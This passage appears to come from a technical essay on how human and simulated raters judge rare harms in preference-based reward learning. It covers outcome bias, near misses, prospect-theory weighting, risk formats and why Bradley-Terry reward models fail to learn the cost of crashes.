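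To test whether such beliefs affect labels, the researchers recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and successfully overtaking a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. These two groups also answered a question about which skills the car still needed to learn. A control group saw no video.

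Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving without accidents. The two clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. One showed faster driving that could go wrong if the car executed it badly, and the other showed slower, more careful driving. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

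People who had seen the crash leaned more toward the careful clips than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means a randomly chosen person from the crash group would lean further toward caution than one from the safe group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The control group did not differ significantly from the crash group (p = 0.229) or the safe group (p = 0.847).

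The researchers discarded a lot of data to get this result. They kept only people who strongly preferred, with extreme confidence, a normally driven car both to one that hit a guardrail and to one that ran a red light. This left 146 people, some of whom they randomly removed so that each group had 46. They then analyzed only the answers that participants had marked as extremely confident, averaging them for each person. They did all this filtering after participants saw the videos, so the videos might have affected which people and answers stayed in the analysis. The effect could be smaller or larger among ordinary raters who are often unsure.

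If this result holds, it is evidence against the idea that raters respond only to what happens in a clip, because the two groups saw the same kinds of accident-free clips and judged them differently. It is weaker evidence that raters can work out the risk for themselves. The groups' beliefs differed because of a video they had seen beforehand, and a video of one crash doesn't show whether the car crashes on one trip in ten or one in ten thousand. The study also didn't measure how often the car crashed or train a policy on the participants' labels, so it can't show whether more caution made the labels better.

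Dandekar and colleagues used simulated raters to examine the effect on training. Their agent moved around a seven-by-seven grid, losing 1 point per step, gaining 200 at the goal and losing 200 on either of two cliff squares. They made it clumsy by having it choose some of its moves at random. The simulated raters labeled 100 runs while assuming a level of clumsiness that could be right or wrong. The table shows the trained policy's average return, with the best result in each column in bold.

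| Random moves the rater assumes | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. When raters assumed a clumsy agent was perfect, it learned to walk close to the cliff and often fell off, but it lost only about 0.4 points with 30% random moves and 1.1 with 50%. In this grid, the opposite mistake did more damage. When raters assumed a perfect agent was clumsy, it lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points.

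They also proved a limit on the damage under simplified conditions, with error-free labels and a policy that follows all of them. Let the discount factor γ be the weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If the rater's estimate of an action's value is off by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

The limit is 3.3 times the error when γ is 0.7, the value used to train the grid agent, and 100 times the error when γ is 0.99. A small misjudgment of the driver's skill could therefore lead to a large loss in a long task, although the formula gives the worst case, not the expected loss.

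### How a result changes the view of a decision

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the rater's problem, in which people judge a decision knowing both the odds and the result. Outcome bias is the effect of the result on their judgment. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

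Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions of every case, spaced well apart. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards said results should not count, but those seven had still shown the bias in their ratings.

In medical cases, participants might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel decided the results and that the person choosing had no further relevant information. In one case, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

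Even the result of a gamble nobody took affected the ratings. Choosing the sure $200 earned 15.1 points if the man learned he would have won nothing by gambling, but 9.3 if he learned he would have won $300. Raters who compare a cautious run with a fast run that arrived early are in a similar position, because they see how much later the cautious run arrived but not the harm that caution prevented.

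A larger replication found a stronger effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people the bypass case, and each person saw only one ending. The decision to operate scored 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Every participant saw an ending, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from success raising the rating and how much from death lowering it. The study also covered only one medical case. Aiyer and colleagues cite similar behavior outside the laboratory from *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow loss that revealed little about the strategy.

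Participants in the two studies differed on whether the outcome should count when judging a decision. Seven of the eight students in 1988 said it shouldn't, but only 44 people in the replication said so, and the average participant there rated the importance of considering the outcome above 4 on a five-point scale. Those 44 still gave ratings 0.75 points higher after a success. For most of the others, "bias" may be the wrong word for the effect, since they thought the outcome should count. Raters who share that view will deliberately prefer the lucky fast car.

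Raters would also have a better reason to judge by results than the participants did. Baron and Hershey point out that results are legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know the odds, and raters usually don't. A rater who sees a car crash can reasonably conclude that it probably drives dangerously.

A safe arrival is much weaker evidence about a car's crash rate than a crash is. Suppose a rater thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per run. After one crash, the odds are 100 to 1 that the car has the higher rate. After one safe run, the chance that it has the higher rate falls only from 50% to 47%. A rater who gives safe arrivals nearly as much weight as crashes would be making a serious mistake, and would make it on nearly every pair because nearly all runs end safely.

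Knowing the odds didn't prevent outcome bias in these experiments either. Printing "crashes in 1% of runs" beneath a clip would give raters the information they need to judge the decision, but seeing the safe arrival could still make the decision look better than it was.

### Near misses

Some runs that end safely still contain a clear warning, such as a car skidding to the edge of a cliff before recovering. Near misses could be very useful in labeling because they may be much more common than crashes. If a car crashes in 1% of runs and has 20 near misses for every crash, about 20% of its runs will contain a near miss. A rater who watches five runs then has a 67% chance of seeing at least one near miss, but only a 5% chance of seeing a crash.

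This helps only if raters treat a near miss as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organizations and managers often do the opposite. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure, and propose that people count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish this feeling of risk from the risk a person would calculate from statistics. Their second experiment gave both groups of participants data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses, so it could test how near misses affect people who already have figures.

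Later work by the same researchers suggests that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a summary of experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger of later situations and made riskier decisions. The title of the Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin work, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, indicates that near misses can also make people more careful.

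A rater who sees the car skid could conclude either that it nearly went over the cliff or that it lost its grip and handled the situation well. A rater who sees skill may trust the car more than one who watched an uneventful drive, and under the model Dandekar and colleagues propose, that trust would carry over to other clips. However, the near-miss research deals with managers and people facing natural hazards, who usually learn of an event through a report or by living through it. A video that shows the wheels at the edge may be harder to mistake for a success.

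### When visible danger can replace a missing crash

A risky run that ended safely can warn a rater only if the clip shows the danger and the rater recognizes it. Most adults know what happens when a car goes too fast toward a wall, but many other tasks are less familiar. A pharmacist who reads a chatbot's advice to combine two drugs may spot a dangerous interaction without seeing a patient harmed, while a rater without that training may see only a clear and helpful answer. The clip may also end too early. If a car speeds toward a blind bend and a two-second clip ends before the bend comes into view, the rater sees fast driving on an open road.

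Raters can use visible danger most easily when the risky behavior gains nothing. If two cars arrive at the same time and one kept brushing past pedestrians, raters can choose the other without knowing how often such driving leads to an injury. When the risky behavior has a benefit, they need to know how large the risk is. In the driving example, with a crash penalty of 50, the fast car is worth choosing if it crashes in 1% of runs but not if it crashes in 3%. A clip may look much the same at either rate. A rater who sees the car taking risks still has to guess whether the time saved justifies them, and that guess will depend partly on how much the rater trusts the car.

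A hidden software fault may leave no trace in a safe run. Suppose one version of a car's braking program fails to respond to pedestrians on 1 trip in 10,000, when an internal counter overflows. On the other 9,999 trips, the car drives exactly as it would with a sound program. Raters who watch clips of those trips can't tell the two programs apart, even if they have experience with cars or are asked about good decision-making. They will split evenly between the programs or choose based on an irrelevant difference, such as the weather. They can notice the fault only if they happen to watch a trip on which it occurs.

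## Stated probabilities and the overweighting of rare harms

Raters would almost never see the braking fault on video, but they can learn of it from a written warning that the car fails to brake for pedestrians on 1 trip in 10,000. In the driving example, a described-outcome query would list the fast car as "arrives early on 99% of trips, crashes on 1%" and the cautious car as "always arrives at the usual time", and the rater would pick one.

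The query also has to convey how bad each outcome is. In gambling experiments the outcomes are sums of money, so participants know what they could lose. A rater who reads "crashes" may imagine a dented bumper or a death, so two raters who agree about the odds can disagree about the label.

### Where the numbers come from

Somebody has to supply the probabilities, and the usual sources are all at their weakest when the harm is very rare.

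Developers can run the policy many times in simulation and count the results, but the missing-event formula applies to their runs too. Tung and colleagues ran each of their robot's actions 50 times per scene. If an action causes a collision in 1% of runs, about 60% of 50-run batches will contain no collision, and the stated probability will be zero. In the other batches, it will be 2% or more. A computer can run far more trips than a rater can watch, and 30,000 runs without a failure would be good evidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. However, a simulator produces only the harms that its developers built into it. If they replaced the car's real braking software with a simple model, the counter overflow will never occur in the simulation.

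Incident records come from real roads, so they can include failures that nobody thought to simulate. But they usually cover earlier versions of the policy, and minor accidents may go unreported. If a new version has a fault that occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that the fault won't occur in its first 5,000 trips.

Developers can also ask people to estimate the risk, but the answers depend on how they ask. In one experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a set of surveys in the UK, members of the public read descriptions of five fictional people and estimated each one's chance of dying if infected. Estimates were highest when participants typed a percentage, lower when they typed a number out of 100, and lowest with a number out of 1,000. The format may also affect professionals. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger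 Scale*, people in Scotland explained what "likely" meant to them. When they answered with a frequency, 54% of users of avalanche forecasts and 53% of forecasters put it at 50% or less. Only 16% to 18% of users did so with the other two response formats. Nobody has yet tested whether forecasters' estimates shift with the format in the same way.

Raters give no weight to an outcome that nobody listed, and overweighting can't correct this because it only inflates stated probabilities. If the developers don't know about the counter overflow, they will write identical descriptions of the sound braking program and the faulty one. Raters can't discover the fault from those descriptions, though they would have at least a small chance of seeing it on video. A list that looks complete may also discourage them from thinking of other dangers.

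### How prospect theory weighs a stated risk

The standard formulas for choices with stated odds come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, which introduced a version called cumulative prospect theory. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. The value function describes how much a gain or loss of size x matters:

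v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because of the exponent, doubling an amount increases its effect to slightly less than double. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss matter more than twice as much as an equal gain.

A second function turns each probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With c below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

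The theory is called "cumulative" because of how it weights several possible losses. The weight of a loss is w(chance of a result at least that bad) minus w(chance of a worse result). Suppose a car dents its bumper on 4% of trips and kills someone on 1%. The death gets a weight of w(0.01), about 0.040, or four times its probability. The dent gets w(0.05) − w(0.01), about 0.072, which is less than twice its probability. The overweighting is therefore concentrated on the worst outcome, which is the one that matters for tail risk.

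In the driving example, the 1% chance of a crash gets a weight of 0.040 and the 99% chance of an early arrival gets 0.91. The two don't add up to 1, which the theory allows when a gamble includes both a gain and a loss. If the rater takes the values at face value, a fast car with a crash penalty of 50 is worth

0.91 × 1 − 0.040 × 50 = −1.07

The rater therefore prefers the cautious car, although the fast car is better by 0.49 on average. The table shows the effects of the weights and the value function separately.

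| How the rater judges the fast car | Its value if a crash costs 50 | Its value if a crash costs 200 | Crash cost above which the rater rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, values at face value | +0.49 | −1.01 | 99 |
| True probabilities, prospect-theory values | +0.29 | −1.39 | 74 |
| Prospect-theory weights, values at face value | −1.07 | −7.02 | 23 |
| Prospect-theory weights and values | −1.88 | −8.54 | 14 |

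The label reverses because the rater misweights the odds. A rater who dislikes losses as much as the theory predicts, but weighs the 1% correctly, still chooses the fast car when the crash penalty is 50. A rater who overweights the 1% gives the wrong label for any penalty between 23 and 99, even if they take the values at face value. Outside that range, the distortion does not change the choice because the two policies are too far apart. Similarly, participants in Kwon and colleagues' driving study chose the better action in 93% of trials when it was much better on average.

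The reference point matters too, and the wording of the query can move it. If the description treats an early arrival as normal, the cautious car brings a sure loss of 1 and the fast car a 1% chance of losing 51. With the full formulas, the rater still rejects the fast car when the crash penalty is 50, but the penalty at which they change their mind rises from 14 to 38. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory predicts how people will frame a choice, so a developer can't calculate in advance which of these thresholds will apply.

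### How firm the figure of 4% is

The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The screen showed each gamble's odds and average value. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, the students still made cautious choices 80% of the time.

There is much less evidence at 1%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for sure, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14. The expected losses are $2 and $4. If value is proportional to dollars, the first answer implies a weight of 0.015 and the second a weight of 0.035. A rater would reject a fast car with a crash penalty of 50 if their weight were above about 0.018, so the first answer implies accepting the car and the second implies rejecting it.

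Tversky and Kahneman described their weighting formula as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The 1% in the driving example is outside that range. Its weight of 0.040 fairly illustrates how a stated 1% can mislead a rater, but a developer should not use it as a correction factor.

### A robot among pedestrians

The study by Tung and colleagues shows what prospect theory would imply for a preference learner if raters followed it. They simulated a robot in corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces, with pedestrians who moved according to a standard crowd model. The robot could go forward, slow down, stop, or turn in various ways. Each simulated run produced five measurements, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them:

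| What the run measured | Weight in the true reward |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far the robot made pedestrians deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress toward the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

One synthetic rater averaged this reward over an action's 50 runs, as in expected utility theory. Another used Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. A third, called "Strong", used a loss factor of 3 and a weighting parameter of 0.50, which gives rare events even more weight.

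Tung and colleagues trained two learners on each rater's labels, repeating the training with five random seeds. The expected-utility learner estimated only the weights of the five measurements, while the prospect-theory learner estimated those weights jointly with the rater's risk parameters. The team scored each learner in new scenes by its action regret, which is how much worse its chosen action was than the rater's choice, according to the rater's formula.

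Each learner did best when it matched its rater. When the rater averaged correctly, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters were a handicap because it had to estimate them for no benefit. With labels from either of the prospect-theory raters, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as the number of labels grew, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher even with more labels. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner was accounting for the rater's caution by distorting the reward.

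Regret is measured against the rater's own formula, including its overweighting of rare harms, so a robot can have low regret and still behave poorly on average. A robot that copied a prospect-theory rater perfectly would reject the fast car when the penalty for a crash is 50. Its regret would be zero, but it would give up an average of 0.49 per trip.

The synthetic raters also differ from the students in one technical respect. Tung and colleagues took the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman but put them into another weighting formula, due to Prelec:

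w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^c)

If 1 of the 50 runs ends in a collision, the stated probability of a collision is 2%. When c is 0.69, Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives that probability a weight of 0.062, and Prelec's gives it 0.077. The "Strong" rater gives it 0.138. The raters in the simulation were therefore somewhat more sensitive to rare collisions than the 1992 estimates imply.

The study had no human raters, so it cannot show that people overweight collisions, only that the learner's assumption matters if they do. The larger problem is that the assumed overweighting comes from studies of people who read the odds, while most raters watch runs. The correction may go in the wrong direction for those raters, because people who learned from samples in the experiments by Hertwig and colleagues tended to choose as if rare events hardly mattered.

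*Experience and rationality under risk* later also found that people overweighted rare outcomes significantly less when they sampled than when they read a description. The difference was clear at a probability of 95%, borderline at 10% and 90%, and not significant at 5%. A learner that assumes overweighting will infer from the choice of a fast car that the rater cares little about crashes, when the rater may not have seen one. In principle, a learner could infer underweighting from the labels, because Prelec's formula underweights rare events when c is above 1. But a parameter for a fixed bias can't capture the error of a rater who missed a crash, because that error depends on which runs they happened to watch.

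### Probabilities too small to take seriously

For harms far rarer than 1%, the formulas are little help. The table applies the same parameter, 0.69, to both of them.

| Stated probability of a loss | Weight by Tversky and Kahneman's formula | Weight by Prelec's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 0.022 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 0.0022 |

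The formulas give nearly the same weight at 5%, but at one in a million their weights differ by a factor of 30. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* notes that nobody has measured weights for probabilities below 1%, so no data exist to choose between the formulas at one in a million. For a survey about tiny risks, it extrapolated from a third formula and got a weight of 0.002 for one in a million with typical parameters, but 0.03 with the parameters of the most extreme participant in the original research.

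All these curves assume that people react to tiny probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found both responses when they had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the average loss at most probabilities. At 1%, the lowest probability tested, bids split into two clusters, with some people offering nothing and others offering much more than the average loss. Raising the loss to $40 produced a similar split.

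*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) used larger stakes and much smaller probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing for protection, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Fewer people refused to pay when the probability was vague than when it was exact. Multiplying a vague probability by 1,000 hardly changed the amounts people offered. How worried people felt explained those amounts much better than how likely they thought the loss was.

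These results suggest that a group of raters may not have a typical decision weight. A rater who rounds the fast car's 1% crash risk down to zero will choose it whether the penalty for a crash is 50 or 200, as would a rater who watched one safe run. Another rater who reads the same description may reject the car at either penalty. The average of the two could look accurate even though neither rater weighed the risk correctly.

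Other studies differ on how common neglect is. *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses* reports that people bought more insurance when losses were less likely, as expected if they overweight rare losses. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, participants learned the exact probability and cost of a hurricane and decided over several periods whether to insure. The decisions of 63% were consistent with expected utility theory, although they may have used some other rule. So some raters may handle a stated risk sensibly, at least when the costs are in money.

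Labeling often involves injuries, which people may judge differently. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* discusses experiments in which people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock, and argues that when people dread an outcome, even large differences in its probability can have little effect on their judgments. If that holds for raters, they could label a stated 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian much the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance. They would then be poor at comparing two policies that can both kill someone, even though stated probabilities should help most with that comparison.

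### The same probability in different formats

A developer who has a reliable number still has to choose how to write it. Another experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* randomly assigned people to see risks of death between 0.1% and 20% in one of four formats. They rated each risk on a slider from "very low" to "very high", which the software scored from 0 to 100. For risks of 1% and above, the ratings compared with the percentage format as follows:

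| Format | Example | Average rating compared with a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| x in 100 | 5 in 100 | About 10 points higher |
| x in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | About 13 points higher |
| 1 in x | 1 in 20 | About 30 points higher |

The researchers worried that people who saw percentages might have just set the slider to the same percentage. They had another group rate the percentages on an 11-point scale, and the two groups' ratings differed significantly only at 20%. Format had its smallest effect at 0.1%, the rarest risk they tested, so the 30-point difference may not apply to rarer harms.

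The "1 in x" effect has support well beyond this survey. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on health risks and rated the evidence for the effect as strong, although six findings of reasonable quality showed no effect. Pighin et al. (2023) note that the format also changes what people say they would do, which makes the format more likely to change a label.

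Studies disagree on whether people perceive percentages and "x in 100" differently. Ancker and colleagues concluded that people perceive the two alike. The COVID-19 survey found higher ratings for "x in 100", while *From numerical to empathy* found the reverse for small probabilities, with ratings 13.8 points higher for percentages. A project should use the same format for both policies in a pair. If raters read that one car crashes on "1 in 100" trips and the other on "2%", they may judge the safer car to be more dangerous.

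Researchers also disagree about which format people understand best. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review for doctors who discuss the risk of broken bones, says frequencies such as "12 out of 100 people like you" are easier to grasp than percentages, and recommends using them. But participants in the COVID-19 surveys rated "120 out of 1000" as harder to understand than "12%", by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

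Icon arrays show a risk as a picture, typically 100 small figures with the affected ones highlighted. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that they help people, including those who are poor with numbers, take account of everyone who is not harmed. An array of 100 figures can't show a risk below 1%, so a harm that occurs once in a thousand trips needs 1,000 figures. *Narrative visualizations* describes a study in which people became much less concerned about a vaccine after seeing the risk of a serious side effect shown as one dot among a million. Ancker and colleagues found that showing only the affected figures, without the unaffected ones for comparison, changes how likely the event seems.

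A stated probability also depends on the period of time it covers. The delivery robot that knocks someone over once in a thousand trips has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a month if it makes 20 trips a day. A rater who dismisses the first figure may take the second seriously, even though both describe the same robot. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) argues that stating the risk over a longer period can lead people to protect themselves against rare disasters. It leaves open whether the effect lasts, which matters for raters who may read hundreds of these descriptions during a job.

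## What the reward model learns from each kind of label

Whether raters watch runs or read odds, each label records only which behavior they preferred. Choosing well between the two cars depends on how bad a crash is compared with how good it is to arrive early, and no single label contains that ratio. At a crash rate of 1%, the fast car is better if a crash is less than 99 times as bad as arriving early is good, and worse if it is more. A Bradley-Terry fit has to estimate the ratio from the pattern of wins and losses across many labels. How accurate the estimate can be depends on what the raters saw and on what the reward model scores.

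### Scoring outcomes from single runs

Suppose a project collects 10,000 labels, each comparing one run of the fast car with one run of the cautious car, and fits a reward model that scores outcomes. About 9,900 pairs will show an early arrival against a usual arrival, and about 100 will show a crash against a usual arrival. Raters will rank the three outcomes correctly, and so will the reward model.

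The distances between the outcomes are harder to learn. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a gap from how often raters choose the worse item. If they choose the early arrival over the usual one 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1, which is correct. But a crash with a penalty of 50 should win only about 2 comparisons in 10^22, and a crash with a penalty of 200 should win far fewer. Even in 100 million comparisons, the crash will lose every time with either penalty, so the labels can't show which penalty is right.

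When an outcome loses every comparison, no finite score fits the labels best. Lowering the crash score always makes the labels more probable, but the improvement soon becomes tiny. When the crash scores 10 points below the usual arrival, the model already gives the 100 crash labels a combined probability of 99.5%, so lowering the score from −10 to −200 can add at most half a percentage point.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps scores small, such as (λ/2) × r² for each score r, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty then determines how low the crash score goes. If the score for the usual arrival is held at 0 and the fit minimizes the penalty plus the total negative log-probability of the labels, the crash score is −3.4 when λ is 1 and −7.2 when λ is 0.01. For the crash score to reach −99, λ would have to be about 10^-43.

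The fast car appears to average +0.96 with a crash score of −3.4 and +0.92 with a crash score of −7.2. The trained policy will therefore drive fast whether the penalty for a crash is 50 or 200.

If raters never make mistakes, the early arrival also wins all of its comparisons. With λ at 1, its 9,900 labels raise its score to +7.2, while the 100 crash labels lower the crash's score only to −3.4. The reward model rewards an early arrival about twice as much as it penalizes a crash because raters saw more early arrivals.

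If no pair contains a crash, the reward model's score for a crash is pure extrapolation. A model that treats a crash as an unfamiliar outcome may score it 0, the same as the usual arrival. One that has learned to reward speed may score it higher, because the faster car won every comparison in the training data.

Later labels can sometimes correct a crash score that is too high. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy kept producing new runs for raters. With that setup, a policy that drives fast will eventually crash, and a rater may see it. A crash score that is much too low is harder to correct, because the policy stops driving fast and raters get no more fast runs to judge. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for learners that get feedback only on whole runs. Fitting a reward model first and then planning with it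 can trap such a learner where it gathers no useful data, and in the worst case no number of runs is enough to escape.

### Why more labels do not reveal the cost

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes the same problem in language models. Raters will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one in nearly 100% of comparisons, and they will prefer accurate health information to dangerous medical advice about as often. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore treats the two improvements as equally important.

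They prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. They consider two developers who agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their labels are identical, so any such algorithm gives both of them the same model, even though one of them would prefer a different one. The same problem arises when one rater assigns a crash a penalty of 50 and another assigns it 200.

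The Bradley-Terry model is supposed to avoid this by using raters' mistakes to measure strength of preference. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference data sets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so nobody can observe how often raters would disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that a developer would have to know in advance how mistakes relate to strength, and can't verify it. They show that even unlimited labels can lead to a poor policy if the chance of choosing an item is proportional to its value rather than to the exponential of its value as in the formula used here.

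Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such answers and reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary label. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for training on wins and losses.

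The method also improved results on the cases raters cared about more. In a test on real chat data, the model trained on amounts produced the preferred response about as often as the other model (51.6% against 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each case by the amount raters would pay, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse where the two responses differed only in style.

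Researchers on a driving project could ask raters what they would pay to arrive early and what they would pay to avoid a crash. The policy needs the ratio of the two amounts, and raters would not have to judge any odds. However, the labelers in the study did not actually pay, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person at every amount. That assumption may be reasonable for better chatbot answers but is hard to believe for the price of avoiding a death.

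A project may not need many questions about strength of preference. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory showing that a small number of such questions limits the harm from relying on rankings alone. That number grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. They suggest that flagging especially poor responses could serve the same purpose.

### Scoring actions from single runs

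A reward model that scores actions gives "drive fast" a single score, and the same 10,000 single-run labels lead it further astray. If raters pick the better result each time, the fast car wins 99% of comparisons, so its fitted advantage is

ln(0.99 / 0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6

The true advantage is +0.49 if the penalty for a crash is 50 and −1.01 if it is 200. The fitted advantage doesn't depend on the penalty. For a crash rate of p, the fitted advantage is ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative only when more than half of runs end in a crash. Making crashes rarer raises it, to 6.9 at 1 in 1,000, even if the penalty is large enough to make the fast car a terrible choice.

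More labels make the wrong estimate look more certain, because its standard error falls from about 1 with 100 labels to about 0.1 with 10,000. Having raters who sometimes make mistakes doesn't correct the estimate either. If they choose an early arrival over a usual one only 73% of the time, the fitted advantage falls to 0.96 but is still the same at both crash costs.

A project that scores outcomes could fix its reward model by correcting only the score for a crash. This fix isn't possible when the reward model scores actions, because it gives driving fast a 4.6 and has no separate score for a crash.

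### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why the Bradley-Terry fit behaves this way. It calls anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context", such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. When a reward model scores actions, a run's outcome is hidden context, because the rater saw whether the car crashed but the model receives only the decision to drive fast.

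They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count:

Borda count of a = average, over all options b, of P(a preferred to b)

The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower, regardless of how much is at stake. In their main example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot stops mentioning it. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the few who need the money.

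The Borda count ranks two cars by their share of wins when they are the only options, but adding other cars can change their order. Suppose the project adds 99 cars that always arrive slightly late. The cautious car beats each of them every time, while the fast car beats each of them 99% of the time. Adding up the win rates gives the cautious car 0.01 + 99 = 99.01 and the fast car 100 × 0.99 = 99. The cautious car now ranks higher, although neither car has changed. It ranks higher whether the penalty for a crash is 50 or 200, but that ranking is right only at 200.

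Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option, the fitted reward model still ranks options by their average value. Raters' everyday inconsistency may roughly meet this condition. The driving example does not meet it, because the value of the fast car varies between +1 and a large loss while the value of the cautious car never changes.

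They also show that the Borda count in effect replaces each value with its rank among the available options. A crash ranks last whether its penalty is 50 or 200. They note that ignoring extremes can be useful when a few raters have extreme views that should not dominate everyone else's. But when the extreme value reflects a real crash, ignoring it hides how bad the crash is.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi found a similar bias against caution in a language model rater, Gemini 2.0 Pro. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. In one answer the model went back to check or revise its work, and in the other it went straight to the result. The rater preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Checking, like careful driving, takes a little extra work every time and helps only when something has gone wrong. Because both answers in each pair were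 correct, the rater saw the extra work without seeing it help.

### Finding the cost of a crash from described gambles

Described outcomes can reveal the cost, because the developer can change the stated odds and see when the rater's choice changes. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, describe this as the probability-equivalent method. The rater compares a sure outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one, and the analyst varies the probability p of the worse outcome until the rater finds the two equally good. At that point,

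value of usual arrival = p × value of crash + (1 − p) × value of early arrival

If the usual arrival is worth 0 and the early arrival is worth 1, then

cost of a crash = (1 − p) / p

If a rater switches from the fast car to the cautious one at a crash risk of 2%, the implied penalty for a crash is 49. Switching at 1% implies a penalty of 99, and switching at 0.5% implies 199. Five consistent answers, each halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, can narrow the switching point from between 0.1% and 10% to within about 15%. Real raters would not switch at a single point, but a developer can fit a Bradley-Terry curve to their answers and find where it crosses 50%.

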